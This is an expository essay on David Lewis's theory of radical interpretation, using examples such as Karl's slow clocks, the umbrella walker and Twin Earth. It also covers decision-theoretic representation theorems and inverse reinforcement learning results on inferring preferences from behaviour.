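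The improved version gives a different result from truth charity when someone's evidence is misleading. Suppose Karl has a ticket for the 9.15 train, and during the night his brother puts every clock in the house back an hour. Karl wakes at nine on a dark winter morning, sees a clock that reads eight, and sits down to a long breakfast. An interpreter who uses truth charity can make him right about everything by saying that he believes it is nine and the clocks are an hour slow, and that he is eating because he doesn't care about the train. Under Lewis's principle she should reject this interpretation, because our way of forming beliefs would not lead anyone with Karl's evidence to think it was nine. She should say that he wrongly believes it is eight, wants to catch his train as most of us would, and thinks he has time to eat.

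This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, a name Lewis later adopted. But Lewis's wording needs a further restriction, so that the interpreter can exclude unreasonable methods. If any rule for getting from evidence to beliefs counts as an inductive method, Karl will always share one with us. It could be a rule for trusting clocks in every life except Karl's.

### What Karl would have done

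Lewis returned to the problem in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he divided the constraints into principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of fit concern how Karl's mental states cause behaviour and change with evidence. Lewis set them out in a simplified model with two functions, which Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, writes as P and U. P here stands for Karl's credence, whereas Lewis had earlier used the letter for the physical facts.

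P assigns a probability to every possible world, or complete way things might be. U assigns each world a number for how desirable it is to Karl. When he receives evidence e, his credence changes from P to P(·|e). He gives no credence to the worlds where e is false, and scales up the others in proportion so that they add up to 1. U stays the same. P and U fit Karl if, after every stream of evidence he might receive, he would perform an act with the highest expected utility according to P(·|e) and U.

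The slow clocks show why the model includes every stream Karl might receive, not only the one he does. Two interpretations of Karl illustrate this. The misled Karl wakes up thinking that eight o'clock and nine o'clock are equally likely, and that the clock has a 90% chance of being right. He values catching the train at 8 and breakfast at 4. The indifferent Karl is certain that it is nine whatever the clock reads. He values breakfast at 4 and catching the train at 0.

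Karl can eat or run for the station. If it is eight and he eats, he gets breakfast and catches the train, an outcome the misled Karl values at 12. If it is nine and he eats, he gets only breakfast. If he runs, he catches the train either way but goes hungry.

Before the misled Karl looks at the clock, he has a credence of 0.45 that it is eight and the clock reads eight, and 0.05 that it is nine and the clock reads eight. When he sees the clock read eight, these become 0.9 and 0.1. Eating then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 = 11.2, against 8 for running. If the clock had read nine, the credences would have been reversed, and eating's expected utility would have been 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8.

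| What Karl sees | Misled Karl | Indifferent Karl |
|---|---|---|
| The clock reads eight (what happens) | eating 11.2, running 8: he eats | eating 4, running 0: he eats |
| The clock reads nine (what might have happened) | eating 4.8, running 8: he runs | eating 4, running 0: he eats |

Karl in fact sees the clock read eight and eats, which fits both interpretations. To choose between them, the interpreter has to know what Karl would have done if his brother had left the clocks alone, and the physical facts include this. If Karl would have run, the interpretation that he is indifferent is wrong.

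What Karl would have done bears on what he wants as he butters his toast, even if he never did it. This is because in Lewis's model evidence changes his credences and not his basic values. Suppose he would have run if he had seen the clock read nine, because he values catching the train. Then he already valued catching it when he woke up, and he still does while he eats. Elliott makes a similar point about a Karl who fears clowns but lives in a town the circus never visits. Part of having this fear is that he would run away if he saw a red nose.

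Elliott is arguing against a common reading of the 1974 paper. Anandi Hattiangadi presents that reading as a vote, in which one voter, representing Charity, ranks interpretations by how well they fit Karl's actual evidence, and another, representing Rationalisation, ranks them by how well they fit his actual behaviour. Elliott concedes that the paper invites this reading, but neither voter considers the clock that reads nine. Suppose Karl is indifferent to the train and would have kept eating whatever the clock read. The voters would still attribute to him the usual desire to catch his train, because his evidence and behaviour that morning are just what they would be if he had that desire.

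### Places Karl never sees

Even with every possible stream of evidence, fit leaves room for absurd interpretations. Consider two worlds in which Karl sees, hears and does exactly the same things all his life. In one, the places he never sees are much like the places he knows. In the other, everyone in those places is in agony. A sensible interpretation gives Karl a much higher credence in the ordinary world and makes the other very undesirable to him. Lewis showed that the interpreter can swap the two pairs of numbers without affecting fit, as in this example:

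| | Sensible interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | credence 0.19, utility 10 | credence 0.01, utility −90 |
| World with unseen agony | credence 0.01, utility −90 | credence 0.19, utility 10 |
| Total credence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average utility, weighted by credence | 5 | 5 |

Nothing Karl could see or do would distinguish these two worlds, so they affect his choices only through their total credence and average utility, and the swap changes neither. The swapped Karl gives the agony world nineteen times the credence he gives the ordinary one and would be glad of the agony, yet he would behave just as the sensible Karl would, whatever evidence he received.

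The interpreter excludes him by using principles of humanity, which favour attitudes that we would find reasonable in someone who had lived Karl's life. Elliott finds in Lewis's writings limits on what people want for its own sake, what they find plausible before they have any evidence, and what sort of thing a belief or desire can be about.

A basic desire for a saucer of mud violates the limit on basic desires. Karl may want some mud to win a bet or mend a wall, but we could not make sense of his wanting it for no further reason. Beliefs about "grue" things violate the limit on content. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word, which applies to green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. Every emerald Karl has examined so far is both green and grue. If he expected all emeralds to be grue, he would expect those not examined before that date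 to be blue. The interpreter should presume that he expects them to be green.

Lewis's reason is that being green is a more natural property than being grue. Green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. He used the same idea to answer a puzzle of Kripke's. Someone doing sums might be adding, or might be "quadding", which gives the same answers for small numbers but always gives 5 if any of the numbers is large enough. We cannot always tell which by asking what they would do with large numbers, because they might give up without answering. Lewis held that they are adding by default, since quadding means doing something different when the numbers get big. Someone could choose to quadd, but they would have to think or say something special to override that default.

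Naturalness also gives the interpreter a reason to reject the shifted scheme for Kurt's language. Being asleep is a more natural property than coming just after a sleeper, so she can prefer the standard scheme without tracing the history of anyone's name. In 1974 Lewis thought his six principles could not decide between such schemes.

Putnam objected that any such constraint is just more theory, because words like "natural" need interpreting too. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to obey the constraint, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. Stalnaker (2004) reports this reply with approval in *Lewis on Intentionality*.

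Stalnaker is less convinced that naturalness can constrain the interpretation of thought as it does the interpretation of language. An interpreter of a language can check how natural a property she has assigned to each predicate, but Karl's behaviour isn't divided into predicates. She could instead limit which sets of worlds may serve as the content of a belief, but Stalnaker doubts that this would stop her from offsetting a strange belief with a strange desire. The swapped Karl supports this doubt, because people being in agony is a perfectly natural thing to have a belief about, so naturalness doesn't exclude him. The interpreter has to exclude him on the grounds that nobody with his life would find widespread unseen agony likely or welcome. This fits Elliott's view that commentators have made too much of naturalness, but it leaves the interpreter relying mostly on limits that Lewis only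 sketched.

### From roles to brain states

Fit and humanity are part of a larger account, which Elliott reconstructs in four steps.

1. State the principles of fit and humanity. They describe how experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions normally affect one another and behaviour, according to folk psychology, the everyday understanding that people use to predict and explain one another.
2. Turn the principles into a joint definition that contains no mental words. In a toy version, there are three states such that round things before the eyes typically cause the first, the first typically changes the second, the second typically causes the third, and the third typically makes a hand reach out. The experience is whatever comes first, the system of beliefs and desires second and the intention third.
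3. Find the physical states that fill these roles, at least roughly, in creatures of Karl's kind. In human beings they are presumably patterns of neural activity.
4. See which of these states Karl is in at each time. These are his beliefs and desires.

Lewis compared assigning contents to such states with assigning numbers to temperatures. We use the number 100 for a kettle's temperature because the relations between numbers match those between temperatures, not because the kettle represents the number. In the same way, we label a brain state with a content to keep track of its typical causes and effects.

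The account therefore doesn't require Karl to have sentences in his head. *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis's 1994 survey of the mind, suggests that mental representation might be more like a map. No piece of a map of Melbourne shows only that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. For this reason Lewis preferred to give content to Karl's whole system of beliefs and desires at once. Stalnaker replies that Karl can still have many beliefs, because a single map shows many things to be true.

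### The threat of a circle

Several philosophers suspect that Lewis assumed part of what he meant to explain. Karl's evidence was that the clock reads eight, but the interpreter can learn from physics only what light enters his eyes. She seems to need the content of his experience before she can work out what he ought to believe. In a 2013 paper that Elliott quotes, Pautz argued that since Karl's experiences help to determine his beliefs, his beliefs cannot also determine his experiences. If so, Lewis would need a separate account of experience.

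Elliott answers that Lewis meant to fix Karl's experiences and beliefs together. Round things typically cause a certain state in Karl, which makes that state a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but a poor one if it doesn't then produce the beliefs and behaviour we expect from someone who has seen something round. The interpreter needn't know the experience before the belief, just as someone solving x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 needn't know x before y.

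That removes the circularity, but some sets of equations have more than one solution. In a case from Pautz's 2021 paper, Karl comes from a planet where every black object has a red object sealed inside it, and every white object a green one. When Karl looks at a black object, his brain state tracks both the black outside and the red inside, and the physical facts do not obviously settle which colour he experiences. Pautz aims the case at theories that explain experience by what the brain tracks, but it is also awkward for Elliott's answer, because Karl's later beliefs and behaviour might not help. Whatever he did about the black he would also be doing about the red.

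Lewis could say that there is no fact of the matter. Pautz replies that even if thoughts can be radically indeterminate in this way, it makes no sense to say that an experience is. Pautz's own theory starts from conscious experience, holding that the brain's internal states determine it, and then uses Lewis's ideas to explain how experience helps to fix the rest. This avoids the circle, but experience then needs a separate explanation.

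Rationalisation faces a similar worry about options. The interpreter has to compare what Karl does with the other things he could do, or presumably with what he thinks he could do. Robert Williams imagines an option-fatalist, who is always certain that the only course open to her is the one she takes. Her behaviour always has the highest expected utility, because she has nothing to compare it with. An interpreter could make anyone count as perfectly rational by treating them as an option-fatalist.

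Elliott again proposes to settle beliefs and options together. Someone who began with reasonable expectations and had an ordinary life would not come to believe that she never had a choice. The model makes the fatalist even stranger, because if she is certain of her one course of action after every stream of evidence, and changes her credences only by updating, she must have been certain from the start of what she would do in every situation she might meet. The interpreter has good reason to reject that under the principles of humanity. This reply therefore works better than the one about experience, although it also relies on principles that nobody has written out in full.

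### Interpretivist or functionalist?

In the 1974 paper, the right interpretation of Karl seems to be whichever best satisfies the principles, given his evidence and behaviour. This is why many philosophers class Lewis, like Davidson, as an interpretivist. But Lewis later advised readers to treat the paper with caution, because it began as a conversation with Davidson and he had granted too much for the sake of common ground.

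*Reduction of Mind* contrasts two ways of applying the same standards of rationality. A behaviourist asks which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of how Karl is disposed to behave. Lewis asks which would make the best sense of the behaviour that Karl's inner state typically causes, both in Karl and in other people who have it.

The difference matters when someone's states don't have their usual effects. A man with total and incurable paralysis isn't disposed to do anything, so the behaviourist has no behaviour to interpret. On Lewis's view, the paralysed man wants breakfast if his brain is in the state that typically makes people go and get it. Lewis also allowed that Karl might want fame and believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone included neither attitude, provided Karl was in the states that normally play the roles of that desire and that belief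 in human beings.

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, because people disagree about what functionalism is. Some use the term for the view that pain is the general property of being in some state that plays the role of pain. Lewis instead thought that human pain is the particular state that plays this role in humans, which he took to be a neural state. Elliott calls him an analytic functionalist because Lewis held that our everyday concept of belief is the concept of a state with a certain role.

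The term "interpretivism" is used just as loosely. Lewis was an interpretivist in the weak sense that he thought standards of rationality are part of what makes a state a belief. But by the 1980s at least, he was not one in the stronger sense, which holds that Karl's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of Karl's own evidence and behaviour.

### Near-enough rationality

In the simplified model, Karl updates his credences perfectly and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No real person does this. Elliott can find no passage in which Lewis wrote that the right interpretation is the one that makes Karl as rational as possible, though many readers have attributed this view to him. Lewis described folk psychology as a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality" and used the simplified model as an approximation. His theory also does not rest on representation theorems,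 which show when a person's preferences alone determine their credences and utilities.

Suppose that on another morning the clocks are right, but Karl leaves the house too late because he misjudges a walk he has done a hundred times. An interpreter who wants to make him as rational as possible will look for a hidden reason, such as a wish to miss the train. If she requires only near-enough rationality, she can conclude that he made a mistake. She also doesn't have to find a clever reading of the rule to excuse the students who turned over the wrong cards.

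Elliott distinguishes this sort of lapse, which folk psychology leads us to expect of everyone, from cases in which someone's mental states work abnormally even by everyday standards. Lewis allowed for both, and even for a madman whose mental states have quite the wrong causes and effects, though he thought such stories stop making sense at some point.

Lewis never said how much rationality is near enough, and he doubted that there was an exact answer. When no interpretation satisfies every principle, several may be equally good compromises. He gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example, and accepted that there may be no fact about which compromise is right.

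Lewis would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and yet disagree about what Karl believes or wants. He wrote that if anyone proved this was possible under the known principles, they would have shown that a principle was missing. He reasoned this way in 1983, when the swapped worlds showed that fit was not enough. His confidence is hard to test, because he would treat any two perfect interpretations that disagreed as evidence of a missing principle, never as evidence that Karl's beliefs are indeterminate.

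## The walker with an umbrella: why choices alone do not fix beliefs

A man goes for a walk and takes an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance that lowers his utility by 1 unit. An interpreter who can see only his choices wants to know how likely he thinks rain is. He may have a credence of 0.2 in rain and stand to lose 10 units if he gets wet, perhaps because he is wearing a suede jacket. Going without the umbrella then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the umbrella is worth carrying. But he may instead have a credence of 0.8 and stand to lose only 2.5, because he is wearing an old jumper. The expected loss is again 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

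On the first interpretation he is an optimist about the weather, and on the second he is a pessimist. The interpreter can't find out which he is by giving him heavier umbrellas. On either interpretation, he would carry an umbrella if doing so lowered his utility by 1.9 and leave it behind if doing so lowered his utility by 2.1. So she can find out the product of his credence and his loss, but not either number by itself.

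### A bet on rain

She might do better by offering him a choice of two free tickets. One wins a prize if it rains, and the other wins the same prize if it stays dry. Suppose the prize is worth 5 to him whether or not it rains. The optimist expects 0.2 × 5 = 1 from the rain ticket and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from the dry ticket, and the pessimist expects the reverse. If he takes the dry ticket, he seems to be the optimist.

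However, a pessimist would also take the dry ticket if the prize were worth 1.25 to him in the rain and 20 in sunshine, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 0.2 × 20 = 4. Those values would be plausible for an ice cream but less so for a cash prize, though he might hope to spend the money in a beer garden.

Further bets don't help, because the interpreter can always turn the optimist into a pessimist by multiplying his credence in rain by four and dividing everything he stands to gain or lose in the rain by four. She does the opposite for dry weather. Carrying the umbrella then loses him 0.25 in the rain and 4 in sunshine, so his expected loss is still 1, and the expected value of every other choice is also unchanged. To get a credence from the tickets, she has to assume that the prize is worth about as much to him in the rain as in sunshine. None of his choices supports this. She relies instead on how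 most people would feel about a cash prize, which makes it a charitable assumption about his desires.

### Looking at the sky

The interpreter can also check the sky. If it is dark and the walker can see it, a reasonable person in his position would think rain likely. Under the principle of humanity, she should then say that his credence in rain is 0.8 and that he doesn't much mind getting wet. If the sky is clear, she should say that his credence is 0.2 and look for a strong reason to stay dry, such as the suede jacket.

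Rationalisation alone allows both interpretations, because each gives the walker a good reason to take the umbrella. If the dark clouds pass without rain, truth charity favours the interpretation with 0.2, which is the wrong result, as it was with the slow clocks. Reference charity and shared-meaning charity don't distinguish between the two, since he is thinking about rain in the ordinary sense on both.

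The interpreter can't rule out the rescaled pessimist just by asking what the walker would have done under a different sky, as Karl's interpreter did with the clocks. Suppose that before looking outside the optimist has a credence of 0.2 in rain, which rises to 0.8 if he sees dark clouds and falls to 0.02 if he sees a clear sky. The pessimist starts at 0.8, and the same evidence takes him to about 0.98 or 0.25. The factors of four still cancel, so the two would make the same choices under either sky. The pessimist would, however, think there was a one-in-four chance of rain under a clear sky, and the interpreter needs a principle of humanity to call that unreasonable.

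### What representation theorems prove

Decision theorists have nevertheless proved that preferences can determine both credences and utilities under certain conditions. A representation theorem states these conditions as axioms. One common axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. If someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a set of credences and utilities on which they prefer one option to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. Experimenters have since estimated utilities from the choices of monkeys and of language models.

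The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in the 1920s. The statistician Leonard Savage proved another in 1954, and in the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved one for a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

| Theorem | What the person has preferences between | One strong assumption | What the preferences determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Gambles, such as A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails | There is a claim the person thinks as likely true as false, and whose truth doesn't matter to them in itself | Credences, and utilities up to a choice of zero and unit |
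| Savage | Acts, each of which has some consequence in every state of the world | Every consequence is available in every state | The same as in Ramsey's |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Propositions, or claims that might turn out true | Every proposition, however specific, divides into more specific ones | For each proposition, only credence multiplied by utility, once the zero and unit are fixed |

Ramsey's method starts with an event like a coin toss. If the walker prefers tea to coffee, but doesn't care whether heads wins him the tea and tails the coffee or the other way round, his credence in heads is one half. The interpreter can then use the coin to measure his utilities. If the walker is indifferent between juice and a gamble that gives him tea on heads and coffee on tails, the utility of juice is halfway between those of tea and coffee. Once she has his utilities, she can work out his credence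 in rain from his bets on the weather.

Yet to compare a prize in the rain with the same prize in sunshine, she would have to offer him a gamble in which the coin decides the weather. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the power of the Almighty, who could offer such a gamble. Savage's assumption causes the same problem. Being caught in a downpour without an umbrella is one possible consequence for the walker, so there has to be an act that has this consequence even if it stays dry. Savage also needs such a consequence to be equally desirable in every state, which is the same assumption as the one about the prize.

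Jeffrey's theory doesn't need impossible acts. Credences and utilities both attach to propositions, and the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it might be true, weighted by their likelihood. A logical truth such as "Either it will rain or it won't" is no news at all, and has a utility of 0. But this theory brings back the problem of the two walkers:

| | Optimist's credence | Optimist's utility | Pessimist's credence | Pessimist's utility | Credence × utility for both |
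|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.2 | −4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| It will stay dry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

Both men would rather learn that it will stay dry than learn nothing, and would rather learn nothing than learn that it will rain. The same method works for more detailed propositions. If a proposition has credence p and utility u, its new credence is p(1 + cu) and its new utility is u/(1 + cu), where c is the same for every proposition. The new credences still add up to 1 because the average utility is 0, and every preference stays the same. In the table, c is −0.75. It has to be close enough to 0 that no credence falls to zero or below, so with this value the optimist's utilities must all be less than 4/3.

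If there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for someone, every value of c except 0 would make some credence negative, so their preferences would determine their credences. But few people have such limitless desires, and it seems odd that someone should need them to have a definite opinion about the weather.

### Davidson's unified theory

Kurt's interpreter began with the sentences he held true, but it was unclear how she could identify them before she knew what he wanted. In his later "unified theory", Davidson had her begin instead with Kurt's preferences about which of two sentences is true. She can know these preferences without knowing what either sentence means. Davidson rejected Ramsey's method because it requires an experimenter to describe gambles to Kurt in a language Kurt understands. He adapted Jeffrey's theory instead, replacing its propositions with sentences.

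Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) set out the procedure in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*. The interpreter first looks for a connective that means "not both", because she can define all the other connectives of basic logic from it. For example, putting "Es regnet" on both sides of it gives a sentence that means it is not raining. Jeffrey's theory helps her find this connective, because it implies that a sentence and its denial can't both be better news than a logical truth. Once she has identified the connectives, she uses Kurt's preferences to work out his credences and utilities. She then knows which sentences he holds true, and can use charity in the usual way to work out what they mean.

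Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find the first observations puzzling, since Kurt might choose a sentence because he believes it or because he wants it to be true. They also cite Wlodek Rabinowicz's objection that Bolker's proof needs more propositions than any language has sentences.

Their main complaint is that Jeffrey's theory doesn't determine Kurt's credences. If he is like the walker, his credence in "Es regnet" could be 0.2 or 0.8. Suppose holding a sentence true means having a credence of more than one half in it. Then Kurt holds "Es regnet" true if his credence is 0.8, and holds its denial true if it is 0.2. So an interpreter who looks for meanings that make Kurt mostly right will try to make different sentences true, depending on which credences she started from.

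### The objection to radical interpretation

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson direct this argument at Lewis as well as Davidson. On their reading, both hold that the physical facts determine the beliefs of a subject they call Karla, and both rely on decision theory to infer her beliefs from her behaviour. They argue that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways: it doesn't settle what she believes, it assumes conditions that no ordinary person meets, or it uses information that the interpreter can't get from physical facts.

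Jeffrey's theorem doesn't settle what Karla believes. She might want a successful career and wonder whether it will snow in London or in Copenhagen next December. Her preferences don't determine whether she thinks a successful career and snow in London are more or less likely than a successful career and snow in Copenhagen. Savage's theorem requires too much. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that it needs only two consequences that are available in every state, but even this is a strong requirement. If Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, one of her acts must have the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.

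Two repairs to Jeffrey's theory need extra information. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla finds more likely, but these are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine, to learning that if there is beef, there will be beer. No choice of meal would reveal this preference, because choosing between chicken with white wine and beef with beer would show only which meal she prefers.

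Elliott replies that Lewis did not need these theorems. Lewis acknowledged their influence but never claimed that Karl's preferences determine his beliefs on their own. The theorems also assume more than the decision theories they are about. Someone can maximise expected utility without any preference about being rained on in dry weather. Savage needs that preference only so that his proof yields unique credences, and the everyday understanding of people that Lewis relied on does not include it.

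Elliott also doubts that an interpreter can infer preferences from choices alone. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To test the second preference, an experimenter might take away the option of changing lanes. But Karl would have to notice that he couldn't change lanes, and might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either. He would then stop, even though he had preferred carrying on. Because his choice depends on what he learns from the change, an interpreter who ignores his evidence will get his preferences wrong.

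This seems right about Lewis, whose interpreter can use evidence and humanity as well as choices. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate part of the reply, and object that the interpreter can't apply charity until she knows what Karla believed before having any evidence and how Karla understood the evidence she got. The umbrella case suggests that the interpreter can sometimes do without this. She can reject an interpretation that gives the walker a one-in-four credence in rain under a clear sky without knowing exactly what he thought before he looked up. But she is relying on her sense of what is reasonable, which may not settle a closer case, such as whether his credence is 0.2 or 0.25. The objection is stronger against Davidson, who needed the credences before he could use charity to work out meanings.

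### Different minds with the same preferences

Suppose the walker's preferences did satisfy Savage's axioms, and the interpreter found the unique credences and utilities that go with them. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the interpreter could still represent the walker as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. The credences are unique only if she assumes that he maximises expected utility.

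For example, his strength of belief might run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so that a credence of 0.2 in rain becomes 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8 and a credence of 0.8 in dry weather becomes 8.2. These add up to 11, although he is certain that it will either rain or stay dry, and certainty is 10. If he subtracts 1 from each strength and divides by 9 before weighing his losses, he will make the same choices as he would with the original credences.

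If a strength of 2.8 does everything in the walker that a credence of 0.2 does in other people, this is plausibly the same psychology in different units. But his preferences alone can't establish that it does, because beliefs do more than guide choices. For instance, they also affect how surprised someone is when it rains.

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek challenged the link between belief and preference with the example of a Zen monk who has no preferences, even about whether he gets wet. He could apparently still think that rain is likely, but an interpreter who had only preferences to go on couldn't work out what he believes. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, notes that such cases have led many philosophers to give up on any account that ties belief closely to preference. Lewis's later theory can treat the monk like the paralysed man. On that theory, the monk thinks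 rain is likely if his brain is in the state that typically makes people who dislike getting wet take umbrellas.

### The planner that does everything wrong

AI researchers ran into a version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what people want from what they do, so that machines can pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They assumed the observer knows the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function R, which gives each action's value to the person in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions.

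For any planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Applied to −R, it does what p would do with R, because the two minus signs cancel. The walker might dislike getting wet and choose the best option. But he might equally love getting wet and always choose the worst:

| | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it | What he does |
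|---|---|---|---|
| Rational walker, reward R | −1 | −2 | Takes it, because it is better |
| Anti-rational walker, reward −R | 1 | 2 | Takes it, because it is worse |

The second interpretation is only slightly more complicated than the first, so its complexity gives the observer little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second interpretation adds two minus signs, which lengthen that program very little in any reasonable programming language.

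Some absurd interpretations are among the simplest. In one, the walker wants nothing and has a planner that produces exactly the actions he performs. A realistic account of a human being has to describe many biases in detail. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that such an account would be more complex than the absurd ones, and that a preference for simplicity would therefore count against it.

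Watching the walker in more situations wouldn't settle what the walker believes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that she can't learn these from behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

These assumptions serve as a principle of charity. Rationalisation excludes the anti-rational walker, because a love of getting wet is no reason to carry an umbrella. But it should require only approximate rationality, as with Karl.

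### Results from 2025 and 2026

Economists have a similar problem when they use a series of choices to estimate what people want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey their methods alongside those of AI researchers. Without further assumptions, behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards and beliefs together. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will follow from their actions match the true probabilities. This is a strong form of truth charity. If it really rains on one day in five, a model with this assumption would give the pessimistic walker a credence of 0.2 in rain and put the badness of getting wet at 10, when for him it is 2.5. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can include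 the effects of beliefs in this way if the model leaves something out.

Assumptions about desires are safer in some cases. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning a game. The researchers could reasonably assume that a server wants to win, but they also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

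An observer who knows all the walker's beliefs still can't fully determine his rewards. Suppose he gains 5 whenever he enters the park and loses 5 whenever he leaves. If he doesn't discount the future and ends up where he started, these gains and losses cancel, so he has no reason to change his route. More generally, the observer can assign any value to each situation, then add the discounted expected value of the next situation to each reward and subtract the value of the present one, without changing which choices are best for him. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this as the exact limit on what behaviour reveals about rewards when beliefs and discounting are known.

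The remaining uncertainty matters when the results of actions change, because two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can then predict different choices. Rawat and Rust report that, for the same reason, an observer who sees someone act in two sufficiently different environments can determine that person's rewards up to a constant. This doesn't help the observer identify the anti-rational walker, because the finding assumes that the person chooses well in both environments.

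In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an observer knows what an AI system is trying to achieve, that the system always does what it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it was trained. Even then, the observer can't determine what the system believes about new circumstances.

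In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and the system knows this. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The system may believe that B would work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%, or that B would work for 40% and A for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, including how blood pressure and recovery were related. The observer can work out only that the success rate the system expects from B in these patients is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the rate it expects from A.

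Bellot and colleagues also considered an observer who doesn't know the system's exact goal. If she can assume that the system counts a patient's recovery as a success at least 90% of the time, the range widens to between 64 points lower and 82 points higher. If she can't assume any connection between recovery and the system's goal, the range runs from 100 points lower to 100 points higher, and she can't infer anything from the system's behaviour in training about which treatment it would choose.

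## Twin Earth: the same brain beside a different liquid

The optimist and the pessimist with the umbrella make the same choices, but their brains presumably differ. In 1975 Hilary Putnam described two people whose brains also match. Oscar lives on Earth in about 1750. His double lives on a distant planet, Twin Earth, where people speak what sounds like English, and has the same feelings and the same thoughts running through his head. The planets differ only in the liquid that fills the lakes, falls as rain and is called "water". On Twin Earth it isn't H2O but a liquid with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart.

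Putnam held that when both men say "Water is wet", Oscar is talking about H2O and his twin about XYZ. He imagined a later spaceship from Earth whose crew at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, but report after analysing the liquid that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ. He thought it had meant XYZ in 1750 too, before anyone there could have known. His conclusion was about words, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon noted that it extends to beliefs.

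The story is flawed because human bodies contain a lot of water, so someone whose body contains XYZ instead of H2O can't be a physical duplicate of someone on Earth. This doesn't matter much, because Putnam had a second example in which the "aluminium" pots on Twin Earth are really molybdenum, and nobody's brain depends on what pots are made of. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers avoids the problem by counting people as twins if their minds have the same functional organisation and conscious experiences, whatever their bodies contain.

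### What each interpreter would report

An interpreter who uses truth charity can't take the twin to be talking about H2O, because his remarks about the water in the lake or the jug would then nearly all be false. They are true if "water" stands for XYZ, but also if it stands for any liquid that looks and tastes like XYZ, including H2O, so she needs something else to choose between these readings. Putnam thought that when people point to a glass and say "This is water", they assume the glass contains the same liquid as most of the other stuff they call water. If the twin believes that water is all one kind of liquid, his belief is true if "water" means XYZ but false if it covers both liquids.

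With reference charity, the interpreter traces the twin's word back through the people he learned it from to the liquid they were pointing at, which was XYZ. She doesn't have to check whether his beliefs about that liquid are true, and in 1750 he may well think, wrongly, that it is an element.

With shared-meaning charity, the result depends on whose word she takes "water" to be. If she treats it as her own English word, the twin falsely believes that his lakes contain H2O. If she treats it as a word of his community, which seems fairer, she still has to work out what the community means by it. His neighbours can't distinguish XYZ from H2O either, so she has to use one of the other principles. Shared-meaning charity matters more in Burge's case, where two communities use a word differently.

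An interpreter following Lewis gives Oscar and his twin the same beliefs, because Lewis wanted the beliefs that guide behaviour, and both men reach for the jug in the same way.

Some philosophers think only this last interpreter gets the case right. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, argues that if both men have in mind the liquid they know by its look, taste and uses, then they have the same thing in mind, and its chemistry is no part of what they mean. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, objects to the idea that whatever happens to be around someone settles what they are thinking about. Suppose you learned the word "crack" from cracks less than half a centimetre deep, but could have learned it from deeper ones. You can't reliably tell the two sorts apart and don't care about the difference. It would be odd to conclude that the deeper cracks would have given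 you a different concept. According to Farkas, a hidden feature matters only if it matters from the subject's point of view, and then the difference in concepts can be traced to a difference inside the subject.

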